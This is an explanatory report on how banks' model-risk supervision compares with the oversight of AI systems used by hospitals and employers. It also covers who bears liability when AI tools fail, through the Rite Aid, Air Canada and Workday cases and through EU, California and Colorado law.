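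Supervisors could also make a faulty model expensive for a bank immediately. Over 40 per cent of the ECB's orders gave banks 12 to 18 months to make a repair, and many allowed longer. But if a fault understated the capital a bank needed, the bank had to use a more cautious figure until it fixed the fault. A bank that missed the deadline could lose permission to use the model.

For market risk, a bank's capital requirement is based on its own estimate of its possible trading losses, multiplied by at least three. The ECB added to this multiplier according to the number and severity of the faults remaining in the bank's model, so a bank could save money by fixing them. The additions averaged 0.63 across 30 banks. Half the banks ended up with a higher multiplier than before, and eight with a lower one.

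Banks that didn't want to repair a model could also apply to use a simpler method with values set by regulators, and some did. The ECB could therefore restrict a model without stopping the bank from lending. An employer without enough recruiters has no similar fallback if its AI system is restricted.

### What hospitals and employers lack

A large hospital group comes closest to a bank's position. It can employ analysts who didn't choose the sepsis alarm, and it eventually learns which patients had sepsis. But no inspector like the ECB's recalculates the alarm's sensitivity and makes the hospital pay more until it improves. The Joint Commission's new certification in responsible AI is voluntary.

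New York employers face an agency that can fine them and demand documents, but for two years it mostly waited for complaints. Banks, like employers, never learn how the people they rejected would have performed, but they learn whether the borrowers they accepted repay, and default is easier to define than good job performance.

A forty-person firm can hardly have independent validators, because whoever bought the hiring assistant would probably also be the one checking it. The firm would need an outside tester or a shared test.

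Bank model checks also differ in whom they protect. American guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and the ECB wanted to know whether banks had enough capital. A model that wrongly refuses loans to reliable borrowers in one part of a city might cost the bank very little and still pass these checks. Other laws deal with discrimination in lending. A hospital or employer that copied the banks' procedures would have to add checks for harm to patients or applicants, which doesn't appear in its accounts unless somebody complains or sues.

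### Too expensive, and too much paperwork?

Before the review began, even the ECB had too few staff to handle banks' ordinary requests for model approvals. It then relied heavily on consultants for the 200 investigations. Because consultancies also work for banks, their contracts required separate teams and a waiting period before the same people could take on related work. The ECB has since planned lighter inspections for less important models and encourages banks to use fewer models.

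American regulators have gone further. In October 2025, as part of a package for banks with less than $30 billion in assets, the OCC said it would no longer criticise a bank solely for how often or how widely it validated its models, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025). Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that the revised guidance of April 2026 is meant mainly for banks above that size, whereas SR 11-7 applied to all banks. A smaller bank may still need to follow the new guidance if it relies heavily on complicated models.

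The new text also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, but the change makes it harder for an examiner to insist on a test before such problems start.

Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, defends the wider change in supervision as a return to examiners' judgement, which he contrasted with "arbitrary checklists" in testimony to the Senate (Gould, 2026). His complaint has some basis, since a bank can produce a long validation report without anyone learning much about the model. The ECB also found cases where a model worked reasonably well but nobody had written down why the bank chose its inputs.

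But judgement requires experienced examiners, and Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* reports that staff cuts have left the agencies with fewer of them. Examiners also need records, because the bank that averaged only its good years could defend that choice more easily if it had never had to record its reasons. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the regulators to reverse changes that curb examiners' powers.

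### Generative AI is outside the guidance

The revised guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers older kinds of AI, such as statistical models that predict defaults. For anything the guidance doesn't cover, banks have to rely on their general risk management. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves.

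The old method probably fits these systems badly. The guidance defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates, which a bank can compare with actual outcomes. A chatbot that explains mortgage terms makes no forecast, so the bank can't check its answers against later defaults. A bank may also use one general-purpose model for 30 different tasks, and the model's developer may change it a month after validation.

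These are reasons to change the method, though, not to go without one. A bank can still list its chatbots, have an independent reviewer grade a sample of their answers, and retest them after an update. Oddly, the exclusion also means that a large bank's detailed guidance covers checking a conventional credit score but not an agent that can move customers' money.

Bank examiners started asking about AI without waiting for new guidance. By June 2026 they were asking banks how they used AI in lending and whether they had "kill switches", and one source said the subject came up in every examination, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October they were also asking whether banks could track AI agents' decisions and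 shut the agents down. Most hospitals and employers have no examiner who routinely visits to ask such questions.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence" in line with an executive order. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that the framework ranks uses by what could go wrong and how freely the system can act, so a simple agent that makes payments may deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that drafts internal documents. Under the framework, validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or its vendor keeps changing it. Examiners may also consider whether the people overseeing a system have the information, authority and practical ability to step in.

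National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says that, for systems banks buy, the framework also covers whether a bank can see what a vendor's agents are doing, whether the vendor reports incidents and changes, and who is responsible for errors. The article suggests that banks add audit rights and notice of major changes to their vendor contracts.

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Banks still have no official standard for how much testing an AI agent needs before it can access customers' accounts.

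## Who is answerable when a deployer's checks fail?

A bank that skips its checks answers mainly to its banking supervisor. When other deployers skip theirs, up to three claims may follow. Suppose the hiring assistant marks applicants down for career breaks, and the employer never compared men's pass rates with women's. A regulator could fine the employer, and a rejected woman could sue for lost wages. The employer could then ask the software company to pay part of the cost under their contract.

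Winning one claim doesn't settle the others. The fine goes to the state, not the applicant. An employer that complies with every AI rule can still lose a discrimination case. The contract doesn't bind the applicant, but it often determines which company ends up paying her.

### Many hands, and the person nearest the machine

Philosophers and political theorists call it "the problem of many hands" when so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. In the hiring chain, one company trained the model, another built the ranking on it, a manager chose the cut-off and a recruiter sent the rejections, so each can blame somebody else.

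A federal judge in California posed a hypothetical to lawyers for Workday, a company that sells hiring software. In it, a vendor knowingly supplies a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who use it don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. If the vendor can't be held liable either, nobody is liable for the intentional discrimination.

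Blame can also fall on one person who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them attentive.

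A recruiter who has to approve 400 rejections a day doesn't have time to find every error. If her employer names her as the human overseer, she may still look responsible for the errors she missed, because its records will include a person's approval of every decision. Ben Green fears that rules requiring human oversight will have this effect, among others. American discrimination law gives her some protection, because applicants normally sue the employer and not its staff.

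### Rite Aid didn't ask whether its system worked

The clearest case of a regulator pursuing a deployer for not testing came in December 2023, when the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to spot people it suspected of earlier theft or other crimes in its shops. When the system reported a match, staff followed customers, told them to leave, called the police, or accused them in front of friends and family.

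According to the complaint, the system linked some shoppers to people enrolled because of incidents thousands of miles away, and it flagged one person at dozens of shops across the country. False matches were more common in shops in areas where the largest racial group was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white.

Rite Aid had bought the technology from two vendors. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* explains that the vendors disclaimed the accuracy of their matching. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid still used the system without testing it, and the agency's guidance to other businesses adds that Rite Aid never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested it. The vendors' disclaimers therefore did not excuse Rite Aid as the deployer, and were arguably a warning that it should run its own test.

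Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, accepting a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023), the company said it had piloted the system in a limited number of shops and stopped more than three years earlier. Because the case settled, no court decided how much testing a retailer owes its customers. The settlement included no compensation for people whom staff had wrongly accused. Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025, so the ban now has little practical effect.

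### Air Canada and its chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to look for a flight. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after booking. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused him a refund.

In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia held that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded damages of $650.88 (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission" (Low, 2024). The airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

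The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada has limited authority because the tribunal hears small claims and its rulings don't bind courts. Hedley (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024) also considered its analysis rather superficial. Sookman (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024) sees the decision as an incremental extension of older law on pre-programmed tools. Still, the result is hard to fault, because a customer can't be expected to check one page of a company's website against another.

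Moffatt's case was also unusually easy to decide. He had a written answer from the chatbot, a clear policy that contradicted it and a loss he could calculate. A rejected job applicant usually has none of these. No vendor was a party to the case, so the tribunal didn't have to divide the blame.

### Can the vendor be liable too?

*Mobley v. Workday* may settle who is answerable for hiring software. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's platform and has been turned down for all of them. He sent one application at 12.55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

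The federal laws he relied on prohibit discrimination by an "employer", which they define to include an employer's agents. Workday argued that these laws don't cover software vendors. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She ruled that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. This applies even when software does the rejecting, because otherwise employers could escape the law by replacing an outside recruiter with a program.

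Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. She let Mobley continue with claims that the tools had discriminatory effects. At that stage she had to assume his factual allegations were true, so the order didn't establish that Workday's software had rejected him or that it had done so unfairly.

Not every supplier would count as an agent. The court gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and filter out everyone over 40. The employer made that decision, so the spreadsheet's maker isn't liable. In *Algorithm as Agent*, the legal scholar Chang (2026) proposes drawing the line by how much the software influences the decision. Under this test, a vendor whose product rejects people before any human sees them is an agent, but a vendor that supplies a plain database isn't, nor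 is a developer that only publishes a model for anyone to download.

Products that recommend candidates to a recruiter are the difficult case. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never overrule the software, even though they are free to. This fits the experiments in which people followed a biased AI most of the time. But Chang's test makes a vendor's liability depend on how carefully its customers' recruiters work, so the same product could make the vendor an agent of one employer but not another.

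Chang's argument is weaker on control. An agent normally works under the control of whoever appointed it, yet employers can't see how the software ranks people. Chang answers that employers keep a right of control because they can cancel the contract, change the settings, audit the results and overrule individual decisions. The right to cancel alone proves little, because customers of almost any supplier have it. The right to audit is better evidence, but a contract that forbids testing, like the one the American law school nearly signed, would remove that right.

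### Where the Workday case stands

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for older applicants across the country to join the age claim. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. More than 15,000 people have joined.

Workday has tried several ways to end or narrow the case. In January 2026 it argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over discriminatory effects. Two federal appeals courts have held the same, according to HR Dive. The district court rejected the argument, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal.

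In June, Lin allowed claims under California law by people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state (Insurance Journal, 2026). The plaintiffs say Workday designed and ran the screening from California. Workday had also argued that it couldn't be liable under California law where the employer wasn't. According to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the court replied that an agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination.

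The plaintiffs asked in September to bring their race, sex, age and disability claims as a class action, which could cover millions of applicants. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to refuse, and to break up the existing group of 15,000. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), Workday argues that each customer sets up the platform differently and makes its own decisions, and that nobody has shown that its tools assessed most of the applications. One of the three disputed features compares the skills in a CV with those in the job advert, and Workday says most customers never used it. Judge Lin plans to hear the class-action request in March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

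In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a Workday spokesperson says "our customers maintain full control of their hiring process". Workday also says it tests its products rigorously for bias. Both statements could be true and still not help a rejected applicant much, because a vendor's tests don't cover each employer's settings. If the judge accepts that those settings differ too much for a joint case, the 15,000 people could still sue individually, but few will pay a lawyer to find out why one application failed.

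### What Europe offers an injured person

In the EU, regulators will be able to fine deployers of high-risk systems for breaching Article 26 of the AI Act once it applies to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms it is whichever is lower, so a forty-person company with a turnover of €6 million could pay at most €180,000. This fine does not cover breaches of Article 27, so national law determines the penalties for failing to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Each country also decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

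An injured person has to look elsewhere for compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or go into service after that date. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

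If a sepsis alarm sold in 2027 is defective and harms a patient by missing her infection, she could therefore claim compensation from the vendor. The hospital would count as a manufacturer if it had the alarm made under its own name, or if it substantially modified the alarm outside the vendor's control and then put it into service. Retraining the model on the hospital's own records might well count as a substantial modification, but moving the alert threshold within a range the vendor allowed for in its risk assessment probably wouldn't. A vendor can't use a contract to limit what it owes the patient.

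The directive doesn't help the rejected job applicant. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or private data, but not discrimination or lost wages on their own. She has to bring a claim under national discrimination law, usually against the employer.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to sue careless deployers for compensation. If a claimant showed that a deployer hadn't used or monitored a high-risk system according to its instructions, as Article 26 requires, a court could in some cases have presumed that this failure caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. EU law now helps a patient prove a case against the alarm's vendor, but the patient has to rely on national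 law if the hospital ignored six months of warnings that the alarm was failing.

### California and Colorado divide the blame

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was more at fault. The law therefore rules out the argument Air Canada tried, but it doesn't settle a dispute between an employer and its vendor.

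California's employment regulations, revised in October 2025, go further. Chang points out that they define an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional function of the employer, even through an automated system. They also make evidence of bias testing, or its absence, relevant in lawsuits. This gives employers a reason to test, although the regulations don't require it.

Colorado is the first state to write a detailed division of liability into its AI law. The state General Assembly's new act requires courts hearing discrimination cases under state law to divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. The developer is liable under this provision only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for, and the system materially influenced the decision.

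A clause that makes one company cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory acts is void. But a developer can still rely on such a clause if it had supplied the required documentation and the customer used the product in a way the developer never intended. Both companies may insure themselves.

In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, the law firm Goodwin expects this to revive some of the testing that Colorado removed from its earlier law, because each company will want evidence that it took care. That is plausible, but Goodwin overstates the change when it says the act rules out joint and several liability, under which a claimant can collect the whole sum from either defendant. The act only declines to create such liability where existing law doesn't already allow it.

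Only the attorney general can act on missing notices and records, and must normally give the company 60 days to fix the problem first. An applicant who never received a notice can't sue over that, but she keeps every right she already had to sue for discrimination.

### Caps, indemnities and warranties

Outside Colorado, who bears the loss depends largely on contracts. A warranty is a promise about the product, for instance that it will perform as its documentation describes. An indemnity obliges one company to pay for claims against the other. A liability cap limits the total that one company can recover from the other.

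In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms for business customers capped each side's liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, with some exceptions. Both companies promised to defend customers against certain copyright claims, but that would not help an employer sued for discrimination. A software company that pays $3,000 a year for a model could build a product that rejects thousands of job applicants and recover only about $3,000 from the model's developer.

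Liability caps are common in the software business, and there is a fair argument for them. A vendor that charges $20,000 a year can't sensibly guarantee every hiring decision a large company makes, and without a cap it would have to charge far more. But when the same contract also disclaims accuracy and restricts testing, the customer carries nearly all the risk and has little means of measuring it.

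Large customers can negotiate contract terms with vendors. Chang notes that Workday agrees on indemnities with its more than 10,000 customers, and considers this the right way to divide the cost once the law has made the vendor liable. Colorado's legislators evidently disagreed, at least about indemnities for a company's own discrimination, since these let a company that has caused harm avoid paying for it. The law firm Duane Morris advises employers to review warranties, indemnities and audit rights together, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies in Colorado check whether their existing indemnities will still be valid.

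### What insurers exclude

Insurers have started to exclude claims involving AI, so a deployer's insurer may not pay when its checks fail. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. For policies that cover directors and professional errors, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI.

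Insurers don't have to adopt these clauses, and the clauses' effect depends on the policy. Discrimination claims by job applicants usually fall under employment practices insurance, which Verisk's clauses don't amend. The clauses also wouldn't apply to facial recognition like Rite Aid's, because it isn't generative AI. A company that uses a chatbot to write about other people has more reason to worry, because general liability policies often cover defamation and the clauses could remove that cover.

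Other insurers see a market in AI risk. In 2025 the company Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the system first, then insures against its performance falling below the initial level. Unlike most auditors, an insurer like this has its own money at stake if the test is poor. But it will want to insure systems that already work well, so an employer with an untested tool may be unable to find cover it can afford.

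### One biased tool, two sets of rules

Take the employer whose hiring assistant passes women at 60 per cent of the rate of men. The employer pays the vendor $20,000 a year, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. The assistant marks people down for career breaks, which is the vendor's fault. The employer raised the cut-off score to 80, which made the gap much worse, and never tested the result. A court finds unlawful discrimination and awards the rejected women $500,000 in back pay. This example leaves out legal fees.

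Suppose first that the women sue only the employer, under federal law. The employer owes them the full $500,000. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that the main federal law on employment discrimination gives an employer no right to make another wrongdoer contribute, so the employer has to rely on its contract with the vendor. If the vendor broke a warranty, the employer can recover $20,000 and bears the other $480,000. If the vendor gave no warranty, the employer probably bears the full amount.

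Now suppose the women sue only the vendor, as Mobley did, and the court decides the vendor was the employer's agent. The vendor owes them $500,000. But if the contract requires the employer to indemnify the vendor against claims about the employer's hiring, and a court enforces that clause, the vendor can recover the money from the employer. The cap doesn't help the employer, because in this contract it limits only what the vendor pays. A ruling that makes vendors liable could therefore still leave the final loss with the employer.

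Under Colorado's new law, the women sue both companies. The court finds the employer 60 per cent at fault and the vendor 40 per cent, so the employer pays $300,000 and the vendor $200,000. The indemnity is void, so the vendor can't recover its share. The cap doesn't bind the women. But if the vendor's documentation had stated that the product wasn't designed for cut-offs above 60, the court might decide that the vendor never intended this use, and the employer would then pay the full $500,000.

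| Rule and defendant | Employer's final loss | Vendor's final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law, women sue the employer, vendor broke a warranty | $480,000 | $20,000 |
| Federal law, women sue the vendor, employer must indemnify it | $500,000 | $0 |
| Colorado, both at fault | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Colorado, use the vendor never intended | $500,000 | $0 |

Colorado's act mentions indemnities but not liability caps. It is therefore unclear whether a cap would hold if the women sue only the employer, and the employer pays the full sum and then claims the vendor's $200,000 share under the contract. The vendor would offer $20,000, the amount of its cap. The employer could reply that a cap this low has the effect of protecting the vendor from its own discrimination, which the act forbids. The vendor could point to a sentence in the act that otherwise leaves contract terms between businesses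 alone. To avoid this argument, the employer should bring the vendor into the original case, which the act allows under the state's ordinary rules.

Under federal law, the employer owes the women the same back pay whether or not it tested the tool, although a test might have led it to fix the tool. Under Colorado's act, failing to test could increase the employer's share of the fault. Nobody knows by how much, because the act doesn't define relative fault and no court has applied it.

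### Which rule would get the tool tested?

One advantage of making only the deployer liable is simplicity. A rejected job applicant knows which employer turned her down and doesn't have to work out which company's software misread her CV. The employer chose the tool and the cut-off. In theory, it can also refuse to buy from a vendor that won't take responsibility for its product, which would make vendors test as well.

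A small employer can't bargain like that and may have little incentive to test. Suppose each employer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing a case like this one. Its expected loss is $480 a year, so it won't pay for a test costing several thousand dollars. If the vendor has 500 such customers, it can expect one lost case every two years. With the vendor's liability capped at $20,000 a case, its expected loss is $10,000 a year, which wouldn't justify spending $50,000 to find the problem with career breaks.

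If the developer alone were liable for the full $500,000, its expected loss would be $250,000 a year, and the $50,000 test would clearly be worth buying. This is the best argument for developer-only liability, because one company can fix a shared fault for all its customers and knows the most about the product. But the employer could then raise its cut-off as high as it liked without risking anything. The developer would probably respond by locking the cut-off or raising its prices. Some employers would be better off with a locked setting, but others have legitimate reasons to choose their own.

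Shared liability gives each company a reason to deal with the part it controls. At Colorado's 60–40 split, the vendor would expect to lose $100,000 a year across its 500 customers, still enough to justify paying for the test. The employer would expect to lose only $300, which might justify spending an hour comparing pass rates in a spreadsheet but not paying for an outside audit. That is reasonable here, because the comparison would have exposed the gap.

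Its drawback is that somebody has to prove who was at fault. The companies will blame each other, and the vendor holds most of the evidence about its software. If courts hold each company liable only for its own share and the vendor goes bankrupt, the women lose $200,000. Vendors may also write narrow descriptions of intended use so that most real uses fall outside them. Courts could limit this by looking at how the vendor marketed and configured the product, since Colorado's act counts those as well as the documentation.

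Liability can also discourage testing, because applicants may use the results in court. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* advises companies to consult lawyers about how to examine bias under legal privilege, which can keep the findings out of court. That may encourage more employers to test, but neither applicants nor the vendor's other customers will learn what they found. California lets a court credit an employer for good testing and count a lack of testing against it, which seems better on this point.

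All of these calculations depend on the chance that somebody sues. If it were 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 1,000, a Colorado employer's expected loss would be $6,000 a year and a modest test would pay for itself. There have been few cases so far, and one reason may be that many applicants don't know employers are using AI, according to experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. From January 2027, Colorado employers will have to give rejected applicants explanations, which should give more of them a reason to ask a lawyer.
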